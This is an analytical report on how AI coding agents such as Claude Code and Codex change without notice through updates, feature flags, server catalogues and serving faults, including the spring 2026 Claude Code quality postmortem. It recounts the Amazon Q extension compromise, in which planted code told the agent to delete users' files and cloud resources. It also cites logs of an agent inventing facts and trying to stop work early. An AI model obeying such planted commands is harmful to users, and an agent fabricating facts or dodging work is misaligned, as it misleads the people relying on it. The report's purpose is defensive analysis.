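In July 2025, Amazon released version 1.84.0 of its coding assistant, the Amazon Q Developer extension for the editor Visual Studio Code, with a stranger's malicious code in it. The code contained commands intended to delete users' files and cloud resources. According to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025), the attacker submitted the code to the extension's public repository.

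AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the incident to a GitHub token, a software access key, in the extension's build configuration. The token had inappropriate permissions, and the attacker used it to add the code to the repository. AWS then distributed the code with the official extension.

Automatic updates delivered code containing a destructive instruction to users of the extension. When a user started the extension, the code ran and tried to call Amazon's command-line agent, but the call failed because the attacker had made a syntax error. OffSeq's *Memory Dump Issue in AWS CodeBuild* reproduces AWS's conclusion that the code therefore changed nothing in customers' environments.

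A checksum would not have helped, because it only confirms that a file is the one the vendor released. Pinning would have protected users on an earlier version but kept the malicious code in place for anyone who had pinned 1.84.0. ReleaseAlert tells users in *CVE-2025-8217* to upgrade to 1.85.0 and remove every installation of 1.84.0.

Users who relied on AWS's first announcement could have underestimated the problem. In a copy on thenote.app, *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), AWS describes an "attempted" code change and says it did not affect end users. Two days later, AWS updated the bulletin to acknowledge that customers had received the code.

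Updates can also loosen restrictions on purpose. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic changed how Claude Code treats mods, which are add-ons that the agent can write for itself. Claude Code no longer asks the user for permission before a mod's tool calls, even if the user has a rule that requires asking. Rules that forbid an action still apply. A user who relied on being asked would have less protection after updating.

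### Delaying updates and reviewing them

A short delay before updating gives other people time to find a bad release, while the user waits only a little longer for security fixes. The delay helps only if someone notices the problem before it ends, so waiting a week protects against malicious code that researchers find in three days but not code they find in a month.

Another flaw in Amazon Q Developer shows the danger of waiting too long to update. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) explains that a malicious project could run commands on a developer's computer once the developer had agreed to trust the project. SC Media reports that AWS released a patch on 12 May, but the AWS bulletin is dated 23 June. Most users received the patch automatically. A team that delayed updates by a week would have had it by 19 May, while a team that updated only after a security bulletin would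 have stayed vulnerable for six weeks after the patch's release.

Claude Code's stable channel provides a delay of about a week with no extra work. Anthropic does not say that security fixes reach this channel any faster. A team that wants more control could pin a version and review new ones every week:

1. Read the changelog entries since the current version, especially those about permissions, models and default settings.
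2. Compare the prompts, using Piebald's archive or the team's own recordings.
3. Try the new version on a few typical tasks with the same model and effort level.
4. Install it for a small group, then for everyone, and raise both version limits.

A team should update immediately if the changelog includes a fix for a flaw that affects it. The team can also raise the minimum required version to stop a dangerous version from starting, but people would still have to restart any open sessions.

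The review is better at finding announced changes than hidden ones. An attacker's code would not appear in the changelog, and most teams could not find it in a compiled program. The delay protects against that kind of attack better than the review does. A few test tasks can also miss a modest loss of quality of the kind some users reported in spring 2026.

Most teams are better off waiting about a week to install updates, with exceptions for security fixes, than updating immediately or pinning a version indefinitely. Vendors regularly fix permission flaws, and an indefinite pin leaves more of them open every month. The Amazon Q release is a good reason not to install every update on the first day, but it doesn't justify staying on an old version for months. A long pin makes more sense for research that compares agents over time, if the agent runs on an isolated machine without passwords or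 private files.

A team should also keep a copy of the last version that worked, because the native installer deletes all but the two newest versions and any others in use on the same machine. Claude Code is released so often that a version from last week may already be gone from the disk.

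## What can a vendor change without a new version?

A pinned copy of Claude Code still connects to Anthropic's servers whenever it runs. Through those servers, Anthropic can switch features on and off, run experiments, and change the model or the machines the model runs on. OpenAI can also send Codex new settings for each model. None of this changes the client's version number.

### How a feature flag reaches Claude Code

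Outsiders know how Claude Code's feature flags work largely because Anthropic accidentally exposed the program's source code. On 30 March 2026, it published version 2.1.88 with a source map, a file that lets developers turn minified code back into the original. The code was public by 31 March, after Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain company Solayer Labs, found the file and posted the decoded program online. According to *Inside Claude Code*, the program had over 512,000 lines in 1,900 files. Anthropic removed the package, but developers had already copied it more than 40,000 times. A spokesperson called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach".

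The leaked files include the engineers' own comments. A public copy, *source dump of claude code*, shows that Claude Code used GrowthBook, a system for feature flags and experiments. The process had five steps:

1. The client identified itself to Anthropic's server. It sent a device ID, a session ID, the operating system and its version number. If it had them, it also sent the account, organisation, email address, subscription type and usage tier.
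2. The server worked out the value of every flag for that user. GrowthBook calls these details "attributes" and uses them to assign people to the variants of an experiment.
3. The client kept the values in memory and saved them in the file `~/.claude.json`, replacing the previous set.
4. When the program reached code that depended on a flag, it looked for the value in memory and then in the saved file. If it found none, it used a default from the code.
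5. The client fetched new values every six hours, or every 20 minutes for Anthropic's employees.

Anthropic's current documentation still describes fetched flags with built-in defaults, though details such as the six-hour interval may have changed since March.

Two people with the same version, model and project files can therefore run different agents. An agent can also change during a session, because the client keeps fetching values while it runs. The version number is one of the attributes, so Anthropic could give people who pin an old version different values from everyone else.

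A flag only selects behaviour already in the client, but it can hold values other than on or off. One flag in the leaked code set the highest version that automatic updates could install, so Anthropic could stop a faulty release from spreading.

Some features controlled by flags later become permanent. *Compare Versions*, a copy of Claude Code's release notes, includes a release that turned on streaming tool execution for everyone. This feature starts tool calls while the model's reply is still arriving. It had previously depended on a flag, and was apparently unavailable to users on Amazon Bedrock and to those who had turned off telemetry (the usage data that the client reports to Anthropic).

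Some differences between users don't need a flag. In the leaked code, plan mode could use three planning agents for customers on Team, Enterprise and the largest Max subscription, and one for everyone else.

Recording the agent through a local logging server can also change it. In the leaked code, the client then reported that server's hostname as another attribute. According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, Claude Code also switches by default from loading MCP tool descriptions on demand to sending them all at the start. With many MCP tools, the recorded request would be longer than a normal one.

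### The plan-mode test of March 2026

In March 2026, a user noticed that the plans Claude Code submits for approval in plan mode had become terse. The cause was an A/B test whose strictest variant capped plans at 40 lines. The engineer responsible explained that the test's hypothesis was that shorter plans could reduce usage without making the work worse, and ended the test.

The leak later that month exposed the design, which an engineer had recorded in a code comment. The following details come from *source dump of claude code*:

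| Part of the test | Details |
|---|---|
| Groups | A control group and three variants named "trim", "cut" and "cap", with increasingly strict guidance on the plan's size |
| Main measure | Average cost per session |
| Guardrail measures, which should not get worse | Rate of negative feedback, requests per session, and rate of tool errors |
| Plan length before the test | A median of 4,906 characters and a mean of 6,207; one plan in ten had more than 11,617 |
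| Source of these lengths | 26.3 million records from the 14 days to 2 March 2026, 82% of them from Opus 4.6 |

The aim was to reduce cost by shortening plans. Opus's output costs five times as much as its input, so a session's cost weights output more heavily than input. According to the comment, a strict cap could shorten the plan but increase total output, because the agent might write a plan, count its lines and then edit it to fit. Plans that were too thin could also lead to more rounds of work on the code, so the engineers tracked requests per session.

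None of these measures shows directly whether the finished code worked. Negative feedback depends on users bothering to give it, and a user who approves a thin plan may not discover a mistake until days later. The comment describes the design but gives no results, so we can't tell from it whether the shorter plans did any harm.

A plan of median length would fit within the 40-line limit only if its lines averaged about 123 characters. Plan lines are often much shorter, so the limit probably affected more than half of the plans in its group.

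The client contained the instructions for all four groups. The server sent "trim", "cut" or "cap" as the value of a flag named `tengu_pewter_ledger`, and the client picked the matching text. Any other value selected the ordinary instructions. Anthropic could start or end the test, or move users between groups, without releasing a new version. Pinning a version that included the test would not have kept anyone out of it. Users whose clients did not fetch flags would have kept the ordinary instructions.

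An audit could have found the cause. In the leaked version, the saved flags are in the `cachedGrowthBookFeatures` section of `~/.claude.json`. If two colleagues got very different plans, they could compare that section and then search the program for the name of the flag that differs. They should not post the file publicly, because it also contains account details.

### Should vendors experiment on people's work?

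A developer uses the plan to check what the agent is about to do. If the vendor shortens the plan without notice, the developer has less information for that check and may not know why. General terms of service that permit experiments don't solve this, because a developer who has read them still won't know that this week's plans leave things out.

Hidden experiments also make results hard to reproduce. Suppose a team rewrote its CLAUDE.md in early March and compared plans from before and after the edit. If the test began in between, the team could have attributed the test's effect to its own edit. Researchers have the same problem if they compare Claude Code with other agents and report only the version and the model.

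Anthropic's own engineers evidently had this problem. The leaked code lets employees set flags by hand, which keeps the company's automated evaluations deterministic, according to a comment in the code. The client ignores the override when an outside user sets it.

The case for experiments is that Anthropic will revise its prompts anyway, and would know less about the effects without a test. Before the plan-mode test, for example, users rejected about 20% of plans with fewer than 2,000 characters and 50% of those with 20,000 or more. Long plans probably come from harder tasks, where the agent is more likely to get something wrong, so these figures can't show whether users dislike length itself. Randomly assigning users to groups separates the effect of length from the difficulty of the task. A test also limits the damage from a bad change to some users, and the vendor can use a flag to end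 the test quickly.

Employees could not easily have judged the change from their own work, because they used a different form of plan mode, with an interview phase, which the engineers left unchanged as a point of comparison. A measured test was therefore better evidence than employees' impressions.

These are good reasons to run experiments, but not to hide them. Anthropic could use the `/status` command to show that a session is part of a test without saying what the test changes, so that the notice has little effect on users' ratings. It could also let users opt out. The remaining participants would be somewhat less typical, but Anthropic has 26.3 million records from two weeks and could do without some of them.

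### Codex's model catalogue

Anyone can read Codex's source code, but Codex also uses data that OpenAI sends separately. *Codex CLI Model Catalogue Architecture* describes three layers:

1. Each release contains a model catalogue.
2. At startup, Codex fetches a newer catalogue from OpenAI, unless the machine is offline or the user has chosen to run open models with the `--oss` option.
3. The user can name a local catalogue file, which takes precedence over the other two.

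The fetched catalogue can add models or change their settings without a new version of Codex. Those settings include the default reasoning effort and the context window, which is the amount of text a model can handle at once.

In December 2025, OpenAI extended this to the base instructions, the main part of Codex's system prompt. In a copy of the change, *override instructions using ModelInfo*, Codex replaces its built-in base instructions with those in the fetched entry for a model, unless that field is empty. The same code also takes the model's default reasoning effort and type of shell tool from the fetched entry.

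OpenAI's developers included an automated test that checks whether Codex uses the instructions a server supplies. A stand-in server offers an invented model with the instructions "Use the remote base instructions only." Codex switches to that model and sends a greeting. The test passes only if the instructions in the request match that sentence exactly.

The test confirms that the mechanism works, but not that OpenAI has used it to change the instructions for a real model. Fetched and built-in catalogue entries have differed in ordinary use, but the reported difference was in the size of the context window. In late April 2026, users found that GPT-5.5 had a context window of 272,000 tokens in the built-in catalogue and 400,000 in the fetched one. Codex shortens a conversation as it approaches the limit, so it did this too early with the smaller figure. There is no comparable evidence of a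 difference in the instructions.

When a model is newer than the installed client, the client's built-in catalogue has no entry for it, so any instructions written for that model have to come from the server.

Users can check whether a model's base instructions differ from the ones built into their installation of Codex. `codex debug models` prints the catalogue that Codex is using, and `codex debug models --bundled` prints only the built-in one. Any difference in the base instructions between the two outputs comes from OpenAI's server or a local catalogue file.

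According to Bolin, an instructions file supplied by the user takes precedence over the catalogue's instructions. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* describes the `model_instructions_file` setting only as an override for the built-in instructions and does not mention fetched ones. A user who depends on the file should record a request to check which instructions it contains.

The file fixes only the instructions. The user can also fix the effort level by setting `model_reasoning_effort`. A local catalogue, named in the `model_catalog_json` setting, covers all of a model's settings, but someone has to update it for each new model.

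Users of an open-source client can see what the vendor can change, but they may not have the current values. Claude Code's users, by contrast, learned about the equivalent system for flags from a leak. Archiving the source code of a Codex version does not save the fetched catalogue, so a company should also save the output of `codex debug models`, ideally with every important run.

### Changes to the model and its servers

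Some changes happen after the request has left the client. In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three faults in the systems that ran its models. The faults had made Claude's answers worse in August and early September:

- A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations.
- A misconfiguration caused some servers to produce wrong tokens, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer.
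- A bug in a compiler, which translates program code for the chips, sometimes made the servers pass over the most likely next token.

Someone who had frozen Claude Code in July would have sent the same kind of request as before and received worse answers. They could have detected the problem only from the answers, not from a recording of the requests, and that would have been difficult because each fault affected only some requests and a model's output varies anyway. The April 2026 postmortem, by contrast, dealt mainly with changes to Claude Code itself.

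A team can look for a decline by running the same tasks regularly with the same client, but this takes many runs. Suppose the agent normally completes 80% of the tasks and a fault lowers this to 70%. By a standard statistical calculation, the team needs about 290 runs before the fault and 290 after it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A team that runs only ten tasks a week would miss most faults of this size.

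Vendors also change their servers on purpose. On 30 October 2026, Anthropic deprecated fast mode, an option for quicker answers, for Opus 4.8 and scheduled its removal for 30 November. After that date, fast-mode requests to Opus 4.8 return an error, whichever version of Claude Code sends them.

If Anthropic's safeguards flag a message, Claude Code may retry it on another model, although users can choose to be asked first. A team that specifies an exact model may therefore still get part of a session from a different one.

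Another server-side list limits which websites the agent can read. Before Claude Code's WebFetch tool opens a page, it sends the site's hostname to Anthropic, which checks it against a blocklist. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the client does this even if the model runs on another company's servers, and it keeps each result for only five minutes. If Anthropic adds a site to the list, an agent may be unable to open a page it read earlier the same day. Users can turn the check off with the `skipWebFetchPreflight` setting, but this also removes the protection against dangerous sites.

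Team and Enterprise administrators can also change the rules in a developer's Claude Code client without a new version, by delivering settings through Anthropic's servers. Since 31 October, Claude Code has applied these settings without asking the user to approve them.

### Agents that run in the vendor's cloud

Claude Code on the web copies the user's repository to a virtual machine that Anthropic manages and runs the client there. Anthropic chooses which version to install, so users cannot pin it with the methods that work on a laptop. An organisation's version limits can stop a version outside those limits from starting, but they cannot install a permitted one in its place.

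Anthropic's changelog for 4 November includes a change to cloud sessions. Anthropic edited the search results for connectors, which link Claude to outside services, to tell the model that the search covers only part of the directory. Users of the local client could find new text like this by comparing two versions, but cloud users have no old version to run.

Recording is also harder because outgoing traffic from the virtual machine passes through Anthropic's security proxy, which the user doesn't control. Project files such as CLAUDE.md still work and remain under the team's control. A team that needs to know exactly which client produced a code change should run the agent on its own machines.

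### How to turn off Claude Code's flags

On 6 November 2026, Anthropic added an environment variable, `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEATURE_FLAGS`, that stops Claude Code from fetching feature flags, so every flag keeps its built-in default. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) identifies the release as 2.1.319. Setting the variable has no effect for a team that has pinned an older version.

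Several other settings have the same effect on flags:

| Setting | What else it does | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEATURE_FLAGS` | Nothing; telemetry stays on | Requires version 2.1.319 or later |
| `DISABLE_GROWTHBOOK` | Nothing; telemetry stays on | An older variable with nearly the same documented effect |
| `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` | Stops the reporting of usage data | Any value turns telemetry off, even `0` |
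| `DO_NOT_TRACK` | Stops the reporting of usage data | `0` leaves telemetry and flags on |
| `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC` | Stops other optional connections, such as surveys | The WebFetch check still runs |

Claude Code also skips the flags by default on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry. Moving to one of these services only to avoid the flags would be excessive, because the move can also change which model a short name selects.

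In the March code, the client fetched flags only if usage reporting was on. The separate variables are an improvement for organisations that want stable behaviour but are happy to share usage data.

Anthropic delivers some Claude Code features through flags, and it lists more than a dozen that stop working or need extra configuration when flags are turned off. One is Remote Control, which lets a user follow a session from another device. With flags off, Claude Code also stops filtering out MCP tools whose definitions Anthropic's API would reject, so one tool with an invalid definition can make a whole request fail.

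The effect on auto mode is more serious. In this mode, Claude Code uses a safety check to decide which actions can run without the user's approval. Since the 6 November release, if flags or telemetry are off and Anthropic's server can't check an action, Claude Code asks the user or refuses. Previously, it used a classifier built into the client. Nobody can answer during an automated build, so the agent may be unable to finish, and the build now reports a failure. Teams can keep the old classifier by setting `CLAUDE_CODE_AUTO_MODE_SERVER` to 0.

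Turning flags off also removes one way for Anthropic to respond to emergencies. The leaked code has a function for flags that impose security restrictions, which treats every such restriction as absent when flags are off. If Anthropic used a flag to disable a dangerous feature, users with flags off would still have that feature until Anthropic released a new version and they installed it.

If flags are left on, developers could test the agent with one set of features on their laptops and run it with another in builds. Features that depend on flags can be missing from the first session after an installation, because the client is still fetching the flag values, and then appear in the next session. This can happen only once on a laptop, but may happen on every run of a build server that creates a fresh machine each time.

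It makes sense to pin the version and turn the flags off for automated builds and research. Neither measure is enough alone, because built-in defaults can change from one release to the next. The team that chose version 2.1.323 for its laptops and builds can use the new variable, and should set it in both places. On a developer's own laptop, where nobody needs to reproduce a session exactly, losing features and security restrictions will usually matter more than an occasional experiment.

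Even with flags off, Anthropic can still change the model's servers, its safeguards and the WebFetch blocklist, and administrators can still send new settings. The variable doesn't stop updates, so a team that sets it without pinning the version still gets new prompts with the next release.

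## What made Claude Code worse in March and April 2026, and would freezing the version have helped?

In March and April 2026, many developers complained that Claude Code had become forgetful and careless. Anthropic's postmortem of 23 April, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, attributes this to three changes to the harness. The changes also affected the Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for non-technical work, but not the API. Unlike the serving faults of 2025, these problems involved software that users install, so users could have avoided some of them by running an older client.

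| Change | Start | End, according to the postmortem | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of high reasoning effort by default | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Loss of earlier reasoning on every turn after an idle hour | 26 March | 10 April, with version 2.1.101 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| A prompt line limiting the length of replies | 16 April | 20 April, with version 2.1.116 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

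### Less reasoning by default

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, Claude Code ran it at high effort. For some users, the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, so the company made it the default and explained the change in a dialog.

Users could switch back with the `/effort` command, and the client remembered their choice. Anthropic later added a notice at startup and a more visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium. One developer, replying to Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, said they had noticed the new default only after the quality of the output "nosedived", and that repairing the results took perhaps a day.

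The postmortem's end date for the lower default effort, 7 April, is correct only for some customers. Version 2.1.94, released that day, restored high effort for Team and Enterprise customers and for people who used an API key or a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock. According to Anthropic's changelog, Pro and Max subscribers got it back only on 22 April, two days after the date by which the company says it had resolved all three problems. For them, the lower default lasted seven weeks instead of five.

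### How the agent lost track of its own reasons

The second change began as an attempt to save tokens. Anthropic's servers keep a processed conversation in a cache, so in an active session they only have to process the newest message. The cache expires after an hour without activity, and the servers then have to process the whole conversation again when the next message arrives. In a discussion started by 6keZbCECT2uB, Cherny gives the extreme case of a 900,000-token conversation, where a single message after the break would use up a significant part of a customer's limit, especially on the Pro plan.

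Anthropic first posted on social media and added a tip in the program to start afresh with `/clear`. It then tested removing old tool results, messages or reasoning when a user returned after a break, and removing reasoning worked best. The client was supposed to do this only on the first request after the break, when the cache was of no use anyway, but a bug made it keep removing reasoning on every later turn.

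Suppose an agent is fixing a login bug and produces three blocks of reasoning before lunch. It locates the fault in the first, rejects a longer timeout in the second because it would break another service, and decides in the third to edit the code that checks passwords.

1. Before the break, every request includes all three blocks, so the model can see why it is editing the password check.
2. The user comes back after more than an hour and sends a message. The client tells the API to keep only the latest block, so the first two disappear. Anthropic intended this.
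3. The model reasons again and produces a fourth block. The client should now stop discarding reasoning, but the next request repeats the instruction. The API keeps the fourth block and drops the third.
4. The same thing happens on the next turn, and on every turn until the user closes the program.

The model still has the messages, its tool calls and their results. It can see that it edited the password check but not why, and it may well try the longer timeout that it rejected in the morning. If the user sends a message while the agent is using a tool, the client counts this as a new turn, and even the reasoning about the current step disappears. This explains why users found the agent forgetful, repetitive and prone to choosing odd tools.

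The bug also made requests more expensive. Each time reasoning disappeared from the conversation, the new request no longer matched the cached one from that point on, and the server had to process the rest again. For Fable 5.2, a newer model, Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens for new input and $0.20 for cached input. The company believes these cache misses caused separate complaints about usage limits running out too quickly.

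*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026), a comment on the postmortem, describes regular use of sessions left idle for an hour, which Anthropic calls a corner case. Willison had 11 such sessions open, after closing dozens more, and estimates that he spends more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones.

### The limit on reply length

Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, and Anthropic spent several weeks before its release adjusting Claude Code to it. One line added to the system prompt told the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail. Anthropic tested the new prompt for weeks, found no regressions, and released it alongside Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

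During its investigation, Anthropic ran ablations on individual lines of the prompt with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

It is hard to tell how serious a 3% drop is because Anthropic does not name the evaluation or give the number of tasks, the number of runs or the margin of error. If the agent normally solved 80% of the tasks, the drop could mean that it solved 77% (three percentage points fewer) or 77.6% (3% fewer tasks). It is also unclear how many evaluations showed no drop. With enough evaluations, one will show a small decline by chance, although chance is a less likely explanation when two models show the same decline. Anthropic blames the line "in combination with other prompt changes", so the line's effect may differ in other versions of the prompt.

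Some users doubted that Anthropic had removed the instruction. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, a Reddit user found brevity instructions in the prompt after the announced removal and wrote a script to counteract them. InfoQ takes the script's success as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but one user's impression of better output is weak evidence without a controlled comparison. The user may also have found a different instruction. He complained about the wording "short and concise", and Piebald's list of prompts from 17 April includes a separate 16-token instruction for short and concise responses. Anthropic promised to remove only the line with the word limits.

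### Why nobody found the causes sooner

Anthropic's testing failed to prevent the problems for a different reason with each change. The tests detected a small loss of quality at medium effort, but the company judged the extra speed worth it, a decision it later called "the wrong tradeoff". The evaluations of the length limit were too narrow.

The bug in the reasoning history got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and employees' own use of the product. It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a test that starts a new session for each task would never trigger it. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One involved message queueing and ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most terminal sessions, so employees often missed it even when they tested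 the public version. Finding the cause took more than a week.

Afterwards, Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty code. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had all the relevant repositories, but not when it used Opus 4.6.

Users' reports were also confusing because the three changes affected different people at different times. On 20 March, someone who had chosen high effort should have noticed none of them. On 1 April, a Max subscriber who returned to old sessions could have had both medium effort and the loss of reasoning. Between 10 and 16 April, an Enterprise customer on the latest version had none of the three problems, while a Pro subscriber still had medium effort. The plan-mode test also made users' experiences differ in March. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in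 feedback.

In *Issue*, a long discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, several developers described a steep decline in Claude Code's performance. Others had noticed no decline, including some who divided their work into small steps and reviewed each one. One commenter pointed out that an independent performance tracker showed no problem.

Anthropic's silence made it harder for users to work out what was wrong. In LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), Kris Kang of the software company JetBrains explains that developers who hear nothing about a change have to guess whether the problem is in their code, their prompt, the model or the tools. Anthropic gave its explanation seven weeks after the first of the three changes.

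### What one developer's logs showed

The best-known evidence from users is an analysis that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, published on GitHub in April. She concluded that developers could no longer trust Claude with complex engineering. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) contains the full text, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote based on benvanik's own logs.

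The analysis covers 6,852 session files from four projects between 30 January and 1 April 2026, with 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning. Several measures changed sharply:

| Measure | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
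| Visible changes of mind per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |

These figures are better evidence than a general impression that the agent had become lazy. An agent that edits a file without reading it can easily break the surrounding code, and benvanik gives examples, such as new code inserted between a function and the comment that describes it.

But the timing does not fit Anthropic's explanation well. Reads per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the following week, more than two weeks before Anthropic changed the default effort. The logs end on 1 April, so they include only a week of the reasoning bug and none of the length limit. Most of the decline in this measure came before any of Anthropic's three causes, although InfoQ considers the symptoms a close match for them.

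benvanik's analysis attributes the decline to shorter reasoning. Claude Code had stopped saving the reasoning text during March, so the analysis estimates its length from a signature attached to each block. In the 7,146 blocks with both text and signature, the two measures were closely correlated (0.971). By this estimate, the median length fell from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February.

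Cherny replied that hiding the reasoning did not reduce it. He said two other changes could have reduced it. One was the lower default effort, which he dates to 3 March, and the other was adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to think. Adaptive thinking had become the default with Opus 4.6 on 9 February, which fits the logs much better. But in the same discussion, the person who wrote the analysis said he had turned adaptive thinking off and set effort to the maximum. If those settings applied throughout the period, neither change explains his results.

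He had also changed how he worked. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time, and in early March he began running five to ten or more, across ten projects. New projects involve different tasks, and someone supervising ten agents may give each one less guidance. The logs are not enough to separate these effects from a change in the agent.

The figures for the good period also come from much less data. The 72 edits to unread files made up 6.2% of all edits, so the period had only about 1,160 edits, compared with nearly 15,000 between 8 and 23 March. Some February records are evidently missing, because every user prompt needs at least one API request, yet the analysis counts 5,608 prompts and only 1,498 requests. The claim that requests increased 80-fold in March is therefore unreliable.

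An even weaker measure is the analysis's count of times the agent tried to stop early or avoid responsibility. A script that looked for phrases such as "good stopping point" caught 173 cases, compared with zero before 8 March. But benvanik wrote the script in response to the problems and added each phrase after an incident, so the list would be expected to match later sessions better than earlier ones. The totals also disagree, since the categories add up to 149 cases and the daily counts to 176.

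The logs are good evidence that one heavy user's sessions got worse, but not of the reason. Cherny found a more direct clue in five transcripts from another user. Cherny reports that every request in those sessions used high effort, which ruled out the lower default as the cause. The model had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number for the payment service Stripe, while its answers were correct on the turns with deep reasoning. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was allocating too little reasoning to some turns, and suggested turning it off with `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_ADAPTIVE_THINKING=1`. The postmortem does not include this among its three causes.

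### Which version would have been the best one to keep?

The table shows what a user would probably have experienced with four different pins, assuming the user left the effort setting alone:

| Pinned version | Lower default effort | Loss of reasoning | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last one before 4 March | Probably avoided; unknown if Anthropic used a flag | Probably avoided | Probably avoided |
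| 2.1.100 | High for API, cloud, Team and Enterprise users; apparently medium for Pro and Max | Present | Probably avoided |
| 2.1.101 | Same as 2.1.100 | Fixed | Probably avoided |
| 2.1.116 | Same as 2.1.100 | Fixed | Removed |

It is unclear how Anthropic delivered each change. The default effort level seems to have been part of the client, since the client sends the effort level with each request and the changelog ties the return to high effort to particular releases. But if Anthropic used a feature flag to lower the default in March, older clients that read the flag would also have switched to medium.

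The evidence is clearer for the loss of reasoning. The client sent the faulty instruction and a new client version fixed it, so the bug was in the client's code. A flag may have determined which users were affected, but only among those running versions that contained the code.

Anthropic removed the length limit "as part of the April 20 release", so that line was probably in the client too. Piebald's list for version 2.1.114, which came out while the limit was in force, has no prompt named after a length limit. The closest is a 297-token prompt called "Communication style", which has instructions to give brief updates and concise summaries and could have included the line. The text may also have been in older clients already, while employees were testing it, and a flag may have turned it on for everyone else.

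Freezing the client at version 2.1.100 would have kept the reasoning bug in place indefinitely, while everyone who updated to 2.1.101 got the fix. A Team customer could reasonably have chosen to freeze at 2.1.100, thinking the trouble was over, because it came out after Anthropic had restored high effort for many users.

Version 2.1.101 was probably the best choice for someone who wanted to stay on Opus 4.6, as long as they also set effort to high. Nobody outside Anthropic had a good way of knowing this at the time. Anthropic's changelog for 2.1.101 lists dozens of fixes, but not the one for lost reasoning. Anthropic identified 2.1.101 as the version with the fix on 23 April, when 2.1.116 was already available and had neither the bug nor the length limit. Even someone who had known this in advance would have avoided only the four days of the length limit by choosing 2.1.101 over automatic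 updates.

A version from before 4 March would have avoided more of the problems but been less secure. It would have lacked the fix in version 2.1.98, from 9 April, for a flaw that could let a disguised shell command run without permission and execute arbitrary code. Even 2.1.101 lacked several fixes from the following week. For example, if a user forbade a command, the agent could still run it by putting `sudo` or `env` in front. Anthropic fixed this in 2.1.113.

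Staying a week behind would not have solved the problem either. The reasoning bug lasted 15 days, so a user with a fixed one-week delay would still have had it for 15 days, starting a week later. Nobody had publicly identified the bug before Anthropic fixed it, so the user would not have known to skip the affected versions.

Other measures would have been more useful than a pin. Setting effort to high solved the first problem on any version. A recording of the client's requests could have exposed all three problems, because the requests contained the effort level, the instruction to discard reasoning and the line about length. To catch the second problem, the user would have had to record a session before and after an idle hour and notice that the instruction appeared again on later turns. A user with an earlier recording from a good week would have been much more likely to spot it.

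### What Anthropic promised, and what it has done since

In the postmortem, Anthropic made several commitments:

- More of its employees will use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, and the company will continue to run ablations on individual lines.
- Changes meant for one model will apply only to that model.
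- Any change that might make the agent less capable will have a waiting period, more evaluations and a gradual rollout.
- An improved version of the internal code reviewer will also go to customers.

The company also reset all subscribers' usage limits and started an X account, @ClaudeDevs, to explain product decisions. InfoQ quotes a commenter who found it deceptive to change the system prompt after publishing benchmark results that used an older one, and who wanted Anthropic to at least tell users about such changes. Anthropic did not promise to publish Claude Code's system prompt or announce each change to it.

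The large prompt cut in July was the main public test of these promises. Anthropic limited the cut to its newest models, in line with its promise, and reported no measurable loss, which implies that it ran evaluations. But the prompt that caused trouble in April had also passed weeks of internal tests. In *Anthropic's 80% Prompt Cut Shows AI Creating Its Own Technical Debt*, Ashley (2026) counts the cut as customers' second migration that summer, because Anthropic advised them to shorten their own instructions too.

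On 30 October, Anthropic again changed how it handles idle sessions, extending a feature called idle compaction to its VS Code extension and desktop app. If a user leaves a conversation of 200,000 tokens or more, Claude Code prepares a summary and uses it when the user returns after the cache has expired. This can remove far more than old reasoning, but Anthropic announced it in the changelog. In the entry for 4 November, it also warned that Claude Code may now drop earlier reasoning when someone resumes a conversation begun on version 2.1.286 or older. These notices are an improvement on April, when Anthropic left the fix for lost reasoning out of the changelog entry for 2.1.101.

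Outsiders can't check most of the other commitments because Anthropic does not publish how many employees use the public version, how long it holds a prompt change before release, or which ablations it has run.

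## Why do users rewrite the vendor's prompts, and does it work?

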